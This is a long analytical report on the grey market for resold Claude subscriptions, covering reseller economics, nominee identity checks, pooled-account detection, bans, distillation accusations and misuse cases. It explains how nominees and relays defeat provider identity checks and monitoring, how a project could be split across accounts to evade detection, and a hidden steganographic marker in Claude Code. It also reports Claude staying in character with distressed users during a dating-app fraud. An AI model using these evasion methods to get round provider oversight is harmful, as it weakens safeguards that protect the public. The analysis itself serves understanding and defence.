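The cheapest advertised Claude check costs about 89% less than the Beijing investor paid in 2019. Cheng calculates a fall of about 98%, but that compares the investor's price with a worker's wage, the higher Bybit offer in 2024. Most of what customers now pay goes to brokers. Azwa's team received about $3 for a job, while customers pay $10 or more for a check.

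A document-and-selfie check is working correctly when a nominee passes it, because the document is genuine and the face belongs to its owner. More accurate face-matching software would only confirm the match. Forged and AI-generated identities can also get past some checks, according to Qian, but a willing person with a real card leaves much less for the provider to detect. Asking for another selfie later would be more of an obstacle, because the broker would have to find the same person again. That would be easier under rental arrangements that let the person who registered the account keep using it.

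### What an identity check costs a reseller

A reseller who pays for subscriptions can treat an identity check as one more expense. Whether the expense matters depends on how much the account earns before the provider closes it.

Let *S* be the monthly subscription price and *k* the cost of having the account verified. Let *V* be the monthly API-equivalent value of the allowance, *d* the resale price as a fraction of the list price, and *T* the number of days the account lasts. If the reseller sells the whole allowance at an even rate, resale pays when

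*d* × *V* × *T*/30 > *S* + *k*

or, put in terms of the account's life, when

*T* > 30 × (*S* + *k*) / (*d* × *V*).

SemiAnalysis's June test gives a *V* of $8,000 for the $200 Claude plan. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* gives a *d* of 0.10, and a storefront in Cheng's investigation charged $20 for verification. At those values, the account earns $800 a month, or $26.67 a day, and recovers the $220 spent on the plan and verification in 220 / 26.67 = 8.25 days. Without the identity check it would take 7.5 days, so the check delays break-even by three-quarters of a day.

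The table below varies the resale price, the share of the allowance that the reseller sells, and the cost of verification. The $160 figure is the markup in a forum advertisement that HK01 found, which asked 2,400 yuan (about $360) for a ready-made Ultra account that officially costs $200.

| Resale price | Share of allowance sold | Break-even, no check | Break-even, $20 check | Break-even, $160 check |
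|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of list | All | 15 days | 16.5 days | 27 days |
| 5% of list | Half | 30 days | Never | Never |
| 10% of list | All | 7.5 days | 8.25 days | 13.5 days |
| 10% of list | Half | 15 days | 16.5 days | 27 days |
| 15% of list | All | 5 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| 15% of list | Half | 10 days | 11 days | 18 days |

"Never" means that the account brings in $200 a month, which pays for the subscription but leaves nothing to recover the cost of the check. In every other row, a $20 check adds 10% to the break-even time, while selling only half the allowance doubles it. Unsold allowance therefore delays a reseller's break-even more than a $20 identity check does.

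Resellers lose more money from early bans than from paying for identity checks. At 10% of the list price, an account that lasts the full month brings in $800, which leaves $580 after the subscription and a $20 check. A ban on day 15 would take away $400 of that revenue, and losing a single day costs $26.67, more than the check. Verification would have to cost $600, thirty times the storefront's price, to wipe out the profit on an account that survives the month.

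The two costs also reinforce each other, because a check takes a larger share of the reseller's profit when the provider finds accounts quickly. If accounts last only ten days, each brings in about $267, which leaves $67 after the subscription. A $20 check then takes 30% of the profit, compared with about 3% for an account that lasts a month.

#### Smaller accounts and stolen cards

An identity check costs a reseller the same for any account, so it takes a larger share of the revenue from small ones. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and, on the June figures, supplies about $800 of usage. A reseller charging 10% of list price breaks even after 7.5 days without a check and after 15 days with a $20 check. A promotional $100 cloud credit brings in at most $15, so the same check would make every such account lose money, at least until bulk buyers negotiated a lower price for nominees. Resellers of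 paid plans would have a reason to switch to the largest plan.

For a reseller who pays with a stolen card, *S* is close to zero, so the check makes up almost the whole cost of the account. The reseller still earns that cost back in less than a day.

Anthropic rewards verification by removing the five-hour limit, which lets a pool use its weekly allowance as fast as its customers send requests. A week's allowance is worth about $1,867 at API prices. Sold at 15% of list price, it brings in $280, enough to cover both the subscription and a $20 check before the first weekly reset. A pool with many customers might cover both in a couple of days, which makes the check worth buying even if Anthropic never asks for it.

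#### What the calculation omits

The formula assumes steady sales, but real sales are uneven. It also leaves out servers, phone numbers, proxies, payment fees and refunds, which lengthen the break-even time. Selling customers' logs or secretly substituting a cheaper model would shorten it.

*V* may also have fallen to about $5,300 when Anthropic's bonus usage ended in July. If so, a reseller charging 10% of list price would break even on an account with a $20 identity check after about 12.5 days, instead of 8.25.

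Some accounts may earn nothing, for example if they are banned immediately after the check. If a quarter of accounts fail this way after the reseller has paid for the subscription and the verification, the rest have to last an average of 11 days instead of 8.25 to cover the losses.

The formula also treats the share of the allowance sold and the account's life as independent, although heavy use may get an account noticed. At a given price, selling the whole allowance for ten days earns the same as selling half of it for twenty. A cautious reseller might therefore use each account lightly and buy more of them, which would increase what the pool as a whole spends on identity checks. How lightly a reseller would have to use each account depends on how long pooled accounts last, which no provider or reseller has published.

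## Detecting pooled accounts and banning them

How long a pooled account lasts depends mainly on how soon the provider notices that more than one person is using it. An identity check cannot show this, so providers also use behavioural detection, which means monitoring each account's activity and comparing it with that of other accounts.

### What distinguishes a pool from a person

No single clue proves that an account belongs to a pool, because honest subscribers do most of the same things.

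| Clue | Why a pool tends to show it | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Customers in several time zones fill the hours when one person would sleep | A developer whose agents run overnight |
| Concurrency | Several customers send requests at the same moment | A developer running several agents in parallel |
| Location | Logins come from changing or unlikely places | Travellers and VPN users |
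| Payment links | One operator pays for many accounts | A parent or small employer paying for several people |
| Similarity across accounts | One operator's software creates and runs them all | Colleagues who share tools and templates |

Links between accounts usually reveal more than the behaviour of any one of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In a later case, an account that turned out to be a relay had a randomly generated email address and sent tens of thousands of messages within days. Anthropic also traced its operator's logins to proxies shared with an account farm it had already banned. An enthusiast might send that many messages, but would be unlikely to share proxies with an account farm.

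Similar prompts across many accounts are better evidence of distillation than of resale, because a relay's ordinary customers have little in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. One network, which managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, made distillation traffic harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests.

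Location can be unreliable evidence. Roman Dushkin, who founded a Russian technology firm, told Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* that an account appearing on three continents within a few hours plainly belongs to a VPN user. But resellers can use residential proxies, which Okta warns are risky to block. Dushkin also claimed that Anthropic treats Russian comments in source code as a warning sign. If so, the test would flag Russian programmers in Berlin as well as Moscow. Payment details can also mislead. By late October Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and listed China as a billing region, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), although Anthropic still did not serve mainland China.

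### Why a relay still hides its customers

Suppose a relay has 200 customers and 30 accounts. One customer's requests may be spread over many accounts, and each account contains requests from many customers. The provider receives the full text of each request but is not told which customer wrote it. It may be confident that the 30 accounts form a pool and still be unable to name, count or ban the 200 customers.

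The provider sometimes cannot review the text either, because under some services' "zero data retention" arrangements it does not keep prompts and answers. Honest businesses want these arrangements to protect confidential work, but the life-science platform described earlier used one to hide its researchers' requests. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, its users continued to reach Claude through partners with such arrangements.

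Anthropic tries to get round this by attributing a whole network to an organisation and acting against everything connected with it. It traced one set of accounts to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compares internet addresses and exchanges evidence with other companies that have seen the same actors. This approach works much better against a campaign run by one laboratory than against a relay serving 200 unconnected freelancers.

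### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, so it can detect what a relay hides. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, it checked whether people connecting through a proxy were in China, used a Chinese server address or had ties to a Chinese AI lab, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. One test compared the computer's time zone with the two settings for China. Another compared the server address with a disguised list of 147 domains of relays, large Chinese companies and rival AI developers, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026).

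Claude Code reported the result using steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary material. It made tiny changes to the text sent with each request, such as replacing an apostrophe with a character that looked the same. A relay that forwarded the text unchanged would also forward the marker, and Anthropic would learn something about the person using the relay.

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the marker at the end of June, and Anthropic said it would remove it. The removal may have had two causes. Okta reports that Anthropic said it had since developed detection methods, while The Decoder presents the removal as a response to outrage on social media.

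In Huxiu's article, a blogger who had just lost one of two Max accounts repeats the Reddit user's description of the feature as spyware. Claude Code can read users' files and run commands, so they have to trust it not to do things they don't know about. The blogger argues that the hidden check broke European data protection law and Anthropic's own transparency principles, and asks which region might be next.

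The data was modest, and many websites read a visitor's time zone. Anthropic had also never offered Claude in China. No regulator's finding supports the legal claim. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a program with that much access could hide other messages in the same way and few users could check. Anthropic could have disclosed that Claude Code looked for signs of unsupported regions without describing the marker. That would have given relay operators some warning, but the marker stayed secret for only about three months anyway.

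The marker could also have flagged the wrong people. For example, a student who had just moved from Shanghai to Boston might have triggered it by using her university's gateway while her laptop was still set to Chinese time.

### The bans of October 2026

On 1 October, Claude users in Hong Kong began reporting that Anthropic had closed accounts they had used through VPNs for months. Emails from the company's safety team referred to "suspicious signals". CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's report, found no published count of the accounts and no new policy on VPNs. The Post interpreted the sudden increase in closures as deliberate enforcement of old regional limits.

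Russian users reported the same thing. According to Inc. Russia, some had paid $200 a month and connected from a single foreign address for more than a year. Managers at the Russian companies Yandex and Sber published the letters they had received. CNews, however, did not find many Russian complaints in early October. Some users in Russia were certainly banned, but the number could be anywhere from dozens to many thousands.

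There had been earlier waves of bans. Inc. Russia reported that several hundred Russian users lost access in May, and the blogger on Huxiu wrote at the end of June that Anthropic had banned almost everyone in China. That must be an exaggeration, since the blogger's own second account still worked.

Anthropic's regional rule is based on where the user is, although headlines said the October accounts were banned for using VPNs. Someone in Hong Kong or Moscow breaks the rule with or without a VPN, and someone in Germany can use one for privacy without breaking it. Most of the people in these reports therefore lost their accounts under a rule that applied to them, however long they had paid.

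These bans would still be errors if Anthropic was looking for resellers, because a programmer in Moscow who has used one account from one address for a year is not running a pool. The phrase "suspicious signals" doesn't identify which rule Anthropic thought each person had broken, so the October reports cannot show how accurately it detects pooling.

Bans have also caught lawful users. In *None-US Claude users*, a post on the forum Hacker News, Amir6 describes waking at 6:48 a.m. Eastern time on 17 June to an email about a possible breach of the supported-country policy. Amir6 had subscribed for more than two years, mostly on the most expensive plans, and received refunds for the subscription and unused credits. The time zone suggests Amir6 was in North America, where Anthropic offers Claude, but nobody has confirmed the details.

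The case of Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular agent program OpenClaw, is clearer. According to Villpress, Anthropic suspended his account for "suspicious activity" on 10 April and restored it within hours, after his post about the suspension attracted attention. Few customers could get that kind of attention. The Russian passport holders described earlier may also belong in this group.

Anthropic banned one user in mainland China after more than a year because its system judged him to be under 18. He told other users that he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese. Anthropic's rules allowed the ban, but the judgment about his age was apparently wrong.

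### Appeals and reversals

The October emails invited users either to appeal or to export their conversations and delete the account. Experts who spoke to Kommersant said that appeals rarely succeed and that Anthropic often calls its decision final. Anthropic's published figures also show that few appeals succeed. In the table below, the totals for the second half of 2025 come from Anthropic (2026), and the earlier rows come from its February and August 2025 reports.

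| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the latest period, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850. This figure doesn't measure how often it bans people wrongly, because more than 96% of banned users did not appeal. Many of them were presumably bots or resellers, but some honest users will have given up or gone elsewhere. The totals also cover every reason for a ban, from child abuse material to spam, and end before the identity checks and mass bans of 2026.

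A successful appeal does not prove innocence. Since at least August 2024, users on a Chinese forum have shared an appeal letter template with an invented excuse, and at least one person recovered an account with it. TMTPost found other results that are hard to explain. In January 2025, a long-standing subscriber appealed against a ban and opened a second account, which Anthropic closed a minute after he paid for it. Anthropic then restored the first account with an apology, and it worked normally with the same network and payment card.

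Honest users would find it easier to appeal if Anthropic told them what they had supposedly done, but resellers would read the same explanations. In October, within four hours of Anthropic publishing an article on its defences against distillation, a Chinese blogger was recommending it as a guide to keeping an account. The company could at least tell users which rule they had supposedly broken, such as those on location, resale or age, without revealing the evidence.

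### How a small error rate produces many wrongful flags

Anthropic says its system for detecting attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure is for distillation, and Anthropic has published no equivalent figure for resale or location. Even a rate that low can produce more wrongful flags than correct ones when the behaviour is rare.

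A hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to pools. Its detector finds 90% of the pooled accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Wrongful flags: 9,990,000 × 0.001 = 9,990

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent accounts, but about 53% of the accounts it flags still belong to innocent people. If the provider ran the test every week and the errors were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag about 5% of innocent accounts in a year, or roughly half a million.

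A second clue helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 80% of the pooled accounts show it and only 1% of the innocent ones do. Requiring both clues leaves 7,200 correct flags and about 100 wrongful ones, so nearly 99% of the flagged accounts are pooled. It also misses 1,800 pooled accounts that the first test had found. But real clues are often not independent. A developer who travels, uses a VPN, pays with a foreign card and leaves agents running overnight may show four suspicious signs that share the same innocent explanation.

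A provider can also respond to a flag with a milder measure than a ban. Anthropic sometimes asks for identification, which lets most innocent people clear themselves, though a nominee can also pass this check. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also caps usage and charges for blocked requests when attempts at distillation persist. The charges make repeated probing expensive, but KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that an innocent customer would struggle to accept paying for a wrongly refused request.

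### Whether bans work

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The life-science platform returned within days of being banned. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Despite the public exposure and mass bans, all three appeared again in Anthropic's September report.

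Bans also tend to come after the provider has been paid. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market prospectus, public by October, that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or terms. TMTPost puts revenue for the period at about $33 billion, which makes that share worth about $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion. Only part of it can have come from resale, since the disclosure covers every kind of breach.

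The best evidence for enforcement comes from October, when Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90–99% less of Claude's reasoning than before. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. An operator banned that quickly has little chance of recovering the price of a paid account. But Anthropic had also restricted access to the reasoning and added filters, so the bans explain only part of the drop. The measurement is Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek notes that it does not show whether the distillers gave up or turned to other providers. It also does not measure ordinary resale, since a relay's customers can get useful code without seeing Claude's reasoning.

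There is less evidence that bans put resellers out of business. Nobody established why some of the services in the CISPA audit closed, and the rise in underground account prices may be due to higher demand as much as scarcer supply.

Some buyers do switch providers after a ban. Inc. Russia reports that many of those banned in October moved to OpenAI, which does not serve Russia either. Inc. Russia recommends Chinese or Russian services as safer. Xiaopai Liu may turn to Gemini if he loses another Claude account.

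Others turn to intermediaries, so banning an individual in an unsupported region can give a reseller a new customer. After the October bans, Maria Filatova, co-founder of a Russian AI platform, advised people who needed Claude itself to use services that provide it through their own infrastructure. One Chinese user who recovered a banned account in 2024 wrote that he now dared to use only relays. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* concludes that the contest between Anthropic and its Chinese users has fuelled the underground market.

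Bans appear to raise resellers' costs and drive some buyers to competitors, but they have not cut off the supply. They also hurt individuals more than pools. An operator with hundreds of accounts expects to lose some and keeps nothing important in them, while an individual may lose a year of conversations and access to a tool they were using. Anthropic would probably hurt the trade more by finding pools sooner than by banning more people with one account.

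### Passkeys and short-lived credentials

Bans would be more effective if replacement accounts were harder to create. Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key, and the user approves each login on a phone or computer, for example with a fingerprint. To create thousands of accounts, a bot would then have to imitate thousands of approved devices as well as fill in the forms.

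Okta sells passkey systems, and its claim that passkeys cannot be "farmed, shared, or bulk-provisioned" is too strong. Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, and some password managers let people share them. Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may be because few services require them. Passkeys are meant to stop automated sign-ups, and Okta reports that one AI video company with a free trial received more than 105,000 such attempts from 251 internet addresses in about three years.

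Okta admits that a passkey will not stop a determined human. A nominee in Indonesia could create one on her phone as easily as she could take a selfie. Handing a stranger an account protected by a passkey would be more awkward than handing over a password, so passkeys might slow the trade in accounts a little. They would work best against operators who open thousands of accounts to collect free credit.

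Okta, which sells such a system, also recommends replacing API keys, which usually work until somebody cancels them, with temporary tokens. A program uses an identifier and a secret to obtain a token with limited permissions. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires. The secret still needs protection, because anyone who steals it can request new tokens.

Short-lived tokens would limit the damage from theft but not eliminate it. The thief in Google's investigation ran up nearly $1 million of usage in under eight hours, so a stolen token that lasted one hour could still have cost the victim more than $100,000. Short-lived tokens would do little about a pool of accounts that the operator opened or bought, since the operator can renew access whenever a token expires.

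## Distillation, misuse and other harms of resale

Governments and AI companies blame resold access for lost revenue, and also link it to the copying of American models, fraud and dangerous research. But even when someone is proven to have misused a model through a relay, the access may not have come from a flat-rate subscription, because relays also use stolen keys, free credits and business accounts. For most of these harms, there is little evidence of where the access came from.

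### Anthropic's distillation disclosures

AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. It made this accusation against Chinese developers three times in 2026.

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The relay network of more than 20,000 accounts mentioned earlier served unrelated customers as well as the laboratories.

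Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to two senior US senators on 10 June. It concerned operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the operators were after Claude's skill in software engineering and multi-step tasks.

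In September, Anthropic published much larger totals and named more developers, including Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) and Xiaomi.

| Disclosure | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three developers |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Included above |
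| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
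| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Adding these totals would count some exchanges twice, because Alibaba's September total also covers 36 of the 45 days in the June letter. If Alibaba's traffic was steady over those 45 days, about 23 million exchanges appear in both figures. That leaves roughly 128 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

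The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training material a laboratory obtained. A coding agent may need fifty exchanges for one task, and at that rate 151 million exchanges would amount to about three million tasks. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its roughly three million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions, and the company has a commercial interest in making them. It also cites the episode to argue for tighter chip export controls. But the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations on 8 September. Their joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and covered models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI as well as Claude, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,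 intel agencies warn* (2026).

### Whether the laboratories used consumer plans

In February, Anthropic said the relay networks spread traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. It had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. None of these is an ordinary $200 subscription. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which would work for either a consumer or a business account.

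The American agencies drew the most direct link between distillation and consumer plans. They accused Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers to cut costs, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists shared subscriptions and proxy networks as separate routes. A laboratory that shares its own plans among its staff is pooling accounts rather than reselling them. The agencies also described transfer stations, so some laboratories may have bought subscription capacity through relays. AP does not report how much traffic came from subscriptions.

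Flat pricing would make distillation cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that an exchange costs 10 cents at list prices. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost $15.1 million through the API. On SemiAnalysis's June figures, the same usage would cost about $378,000 through fully used $200 Claude plans, and about 630 plans could supply it over three months. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, so subscriptions could have supplied it, but this doesn't prove that they did.

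A company of Alibaba's size could probably have paid the full $15.1 million, but Anthropic would not have sold it access at any price. The laboratories may therefore have valued the false identities more than the discount. If so, ending flat-rate plans would raise the cost of distillation but do little to prevent it.

### What the accused companies and Beijing replied

The companies have made few public replies, though this is not an admission. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

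Others have defended them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. A Foreign Ministry spokesman attributed China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that such accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that Chinese and American models are released very close together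 and that some Chinese models already lead in certain abilities.

The ministry denied the distillation but called the practice widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Both claims can be true, since a practice can be common even if a particular company hasn't engaged in it.

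The ministry replied to the September advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

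Most of this doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which is about the fake accounts and the evasion of its regional limits. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. The ministry calls the accusations baseless but doesn't offer another explanation for the accounts. Its point about release dates is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but MiniMax was able to start collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day.

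The charge of double standards is stronger. In 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a notably sceptical reaction to the February accusations for this reason. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes the lawsuits against American AI companies and says that legitimate developers often distil other systems. These objections matter for what the law should permit, but the accounts are still fraudulent. American export law may not help Anthropic either. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API is not exporting it. Supporters of new legislation want to close that gap.

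### A consumer market or a laboratory scheme

Qian argues that American officials and Anthropic have misread the relay trade. A White House memo of 23 April and Anthropic's February disclosure both present relays as tools that a few Chinese laboratories use to extract American models. Qian describes a much larger consumer market that operates openly, in which the laboratories are only some of the customers.

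Anthropic's September findings mostly support Qian. Alibaba and its rivals shared some relay accounts, which would be odd if each laboratory had built a private network. But the laboratories do more than buy whatever capacity the relays sell. MiniMax ran its own relay, and the American agencies say Chinese developers spread their requests across providers to avoid detection.

American sanctions on the six companies might therefore remove some of the relays' biggest customers without closing the relays. Closing relays would inconvenience the laboratories, but those that buy their own subscriptions or use cloud accounts could carry on.

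### How much distillation helps

The American agencies call distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They add that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excludes what it spent acquiring distilled data. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, also concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found evidence independent of Anthropic's records that Chinese researchers are deliberately trying to distil the reasoning of frontier models. The evidence comes from Chinese research papers, some of which deal with avoiding detection. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of this work. The papers are good evidence of intent, but they do not show how much commercial models gained from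 the techniques.

Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. The laboratories may have used their material less effectively than Anthropic did. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so a laboratory cannot use it to fully overcome a shortage of computing power.

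US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China can "never get ahead" because its companies distil American models. If the Commerce Ministry is right that some Chinese models already lead in certain abilities, copying cannot fully explain them. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time and money, but it is much harder to say how much of Kimi's or Qwen's quality came from it, because the companies also do their own research.

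Distillation is a safety concern because a copy may acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Kratsios gave a similar warning about lost guardrails in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The danger depends partly on whether the developer adds its own safeguards after training. If it publishes the model without them, Anthropic can't stop misuse by blocking requests or closing accounts.

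### The dating-app fraud

The Chinese dating-app studio described earlier is the clearest case of fraud through relays. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised its service as fully human and targeted users in the United States. Users had a quota for messages and matches, which they could refill by buying coins. The studio also hired real people for tasks such as live video calls, to reassure users who might have become suspicious.

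Their 2.36 million messages average up to 94 per person. When some users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude stayed in character.

The fraud is strongly linked to resale, because resellers supplied the studio's access, but only weakly linked to consumer subscriptions, since many of the banned accounts were throwaway organisations. It may not have depended on Claude. The studio already used other companies' models to suggest replies and generate pictures, and might have found another one to play the personas.

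Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the charges nor the deception. The best sign of fraud was that one operator was running thousands of supposed people, and rotating accounts made that harder to see.

### State-linked biology research

The biology cases are more worrying but harder to judge. In May 2026, an automated classifier that screens requests for dangerous content blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have helped develop treatments for a virus or made the virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

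Anthropic's investigation led to the life-science platform described earlier. Its developers had used Claude, through grey-market resellers, to help build it, and had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The consumer subscriptions they turned to after the ban are the most specific link between consumer plans and dangerous research, but the link is indirect, because the developers used the subscriptions to write software and the scientists reached Claude by another route.

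A customer of a separate relay drafted the grant application mentioned earlier, which was for research at a state-associated laboratory on weakening a virus. The same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, and the classifier let the request through.

Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls. It does not claim that these scientists intended harm or that Claude has brought a biological attack close, and it withholds their names and countries. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

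This kind of use also does not require a relay. Another researcher in an unsupported region reached Claude through a rented server in the United States and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. Anthropic could follow the project closely enough to estimate that Claude had provided mainly clerical help. The relay customer's grant took about an hour and reached Anthropic mixed with other people's work, so Anthropic had much less information with which to assess it.

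### What a provider loses when many people share an account

Qian points out that monitoring, identity checks and suspensions all depend on a provider being able to connect behaviour to a particular person. A relay breaks that connection, because the account holder may be a nominee who has never used Claude.

The provider also loses a usable history of each customer's requests. In the earlier example of 200 customers sharing 30 accounts, suppose the provider reviews any account with five flagged requests. A customer who sends ten dangerous requests, each through a randomly chosen account, will probably send no more than two through any one account. But if every customer sets off one false alarm, each account collects six or seven, and the provider reviews the whole pool because of harmless requests.

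The provider loses less within a single conversation. A coding agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider can still read the full task even if the relay switches accounts halfway. But the provider loses the link between conversations, so someone could split a dangerous project into several innocent-looking conversations and send each through a different account. Anthropic's Clio system searches for patterns across accounts and once found a network using similar prompts to produce spam, but a project split into stages may have no repeated pattern.

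When a relay's customer causes a ban, the relay operator loses an account, but the customer may not notice. A warning would not reach that customer either.

Pooling does much less damage to safeguards that examine the request itself. The classifier that blocked the grant application in May did not depend on who had written it. But it could not have settled the relay customer's case, because that request was acceptable from some people and alarming from others.

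Qian goes further and suggests that a terrorist could plausibly reach a frontier model by the same methods as a developer in China. This is an inference from how relays work, not a documented case, but it is reasonable because a relay that requires only payment has no way to exclude a terrorist.

### Nominees and unwitting households

A nominee who is paid a dollar or two to pass an identity check may have her name attached to everything later done with the account. If a buyer, who has supplied no identity document, uses the account for fraud, the records will lead investigators to the nominee first. Anthropic may also refuse her an account of her own later, if it bans the person as well as the email address.

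Qian warns that sellers could also reuse nominees' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, fabricate employment records or make deepfakes, but does not document any such reuse of a Claude nominee's face. There is a precedent in the black market around Worldcoin, a project that verified people by scanning their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for less than $30.

The risk to a nominee depends on who keeps the images of her ID card and face. If she takes them in the verification company's own system, the broker need not receive a copy. If she sends them to the broker first, or the broker films the check, she cannot know how often someone will reuse them. A provider could refuse to verify the same face repeatedly, but that would not stop someone from using her images to pass a bank's identity check.

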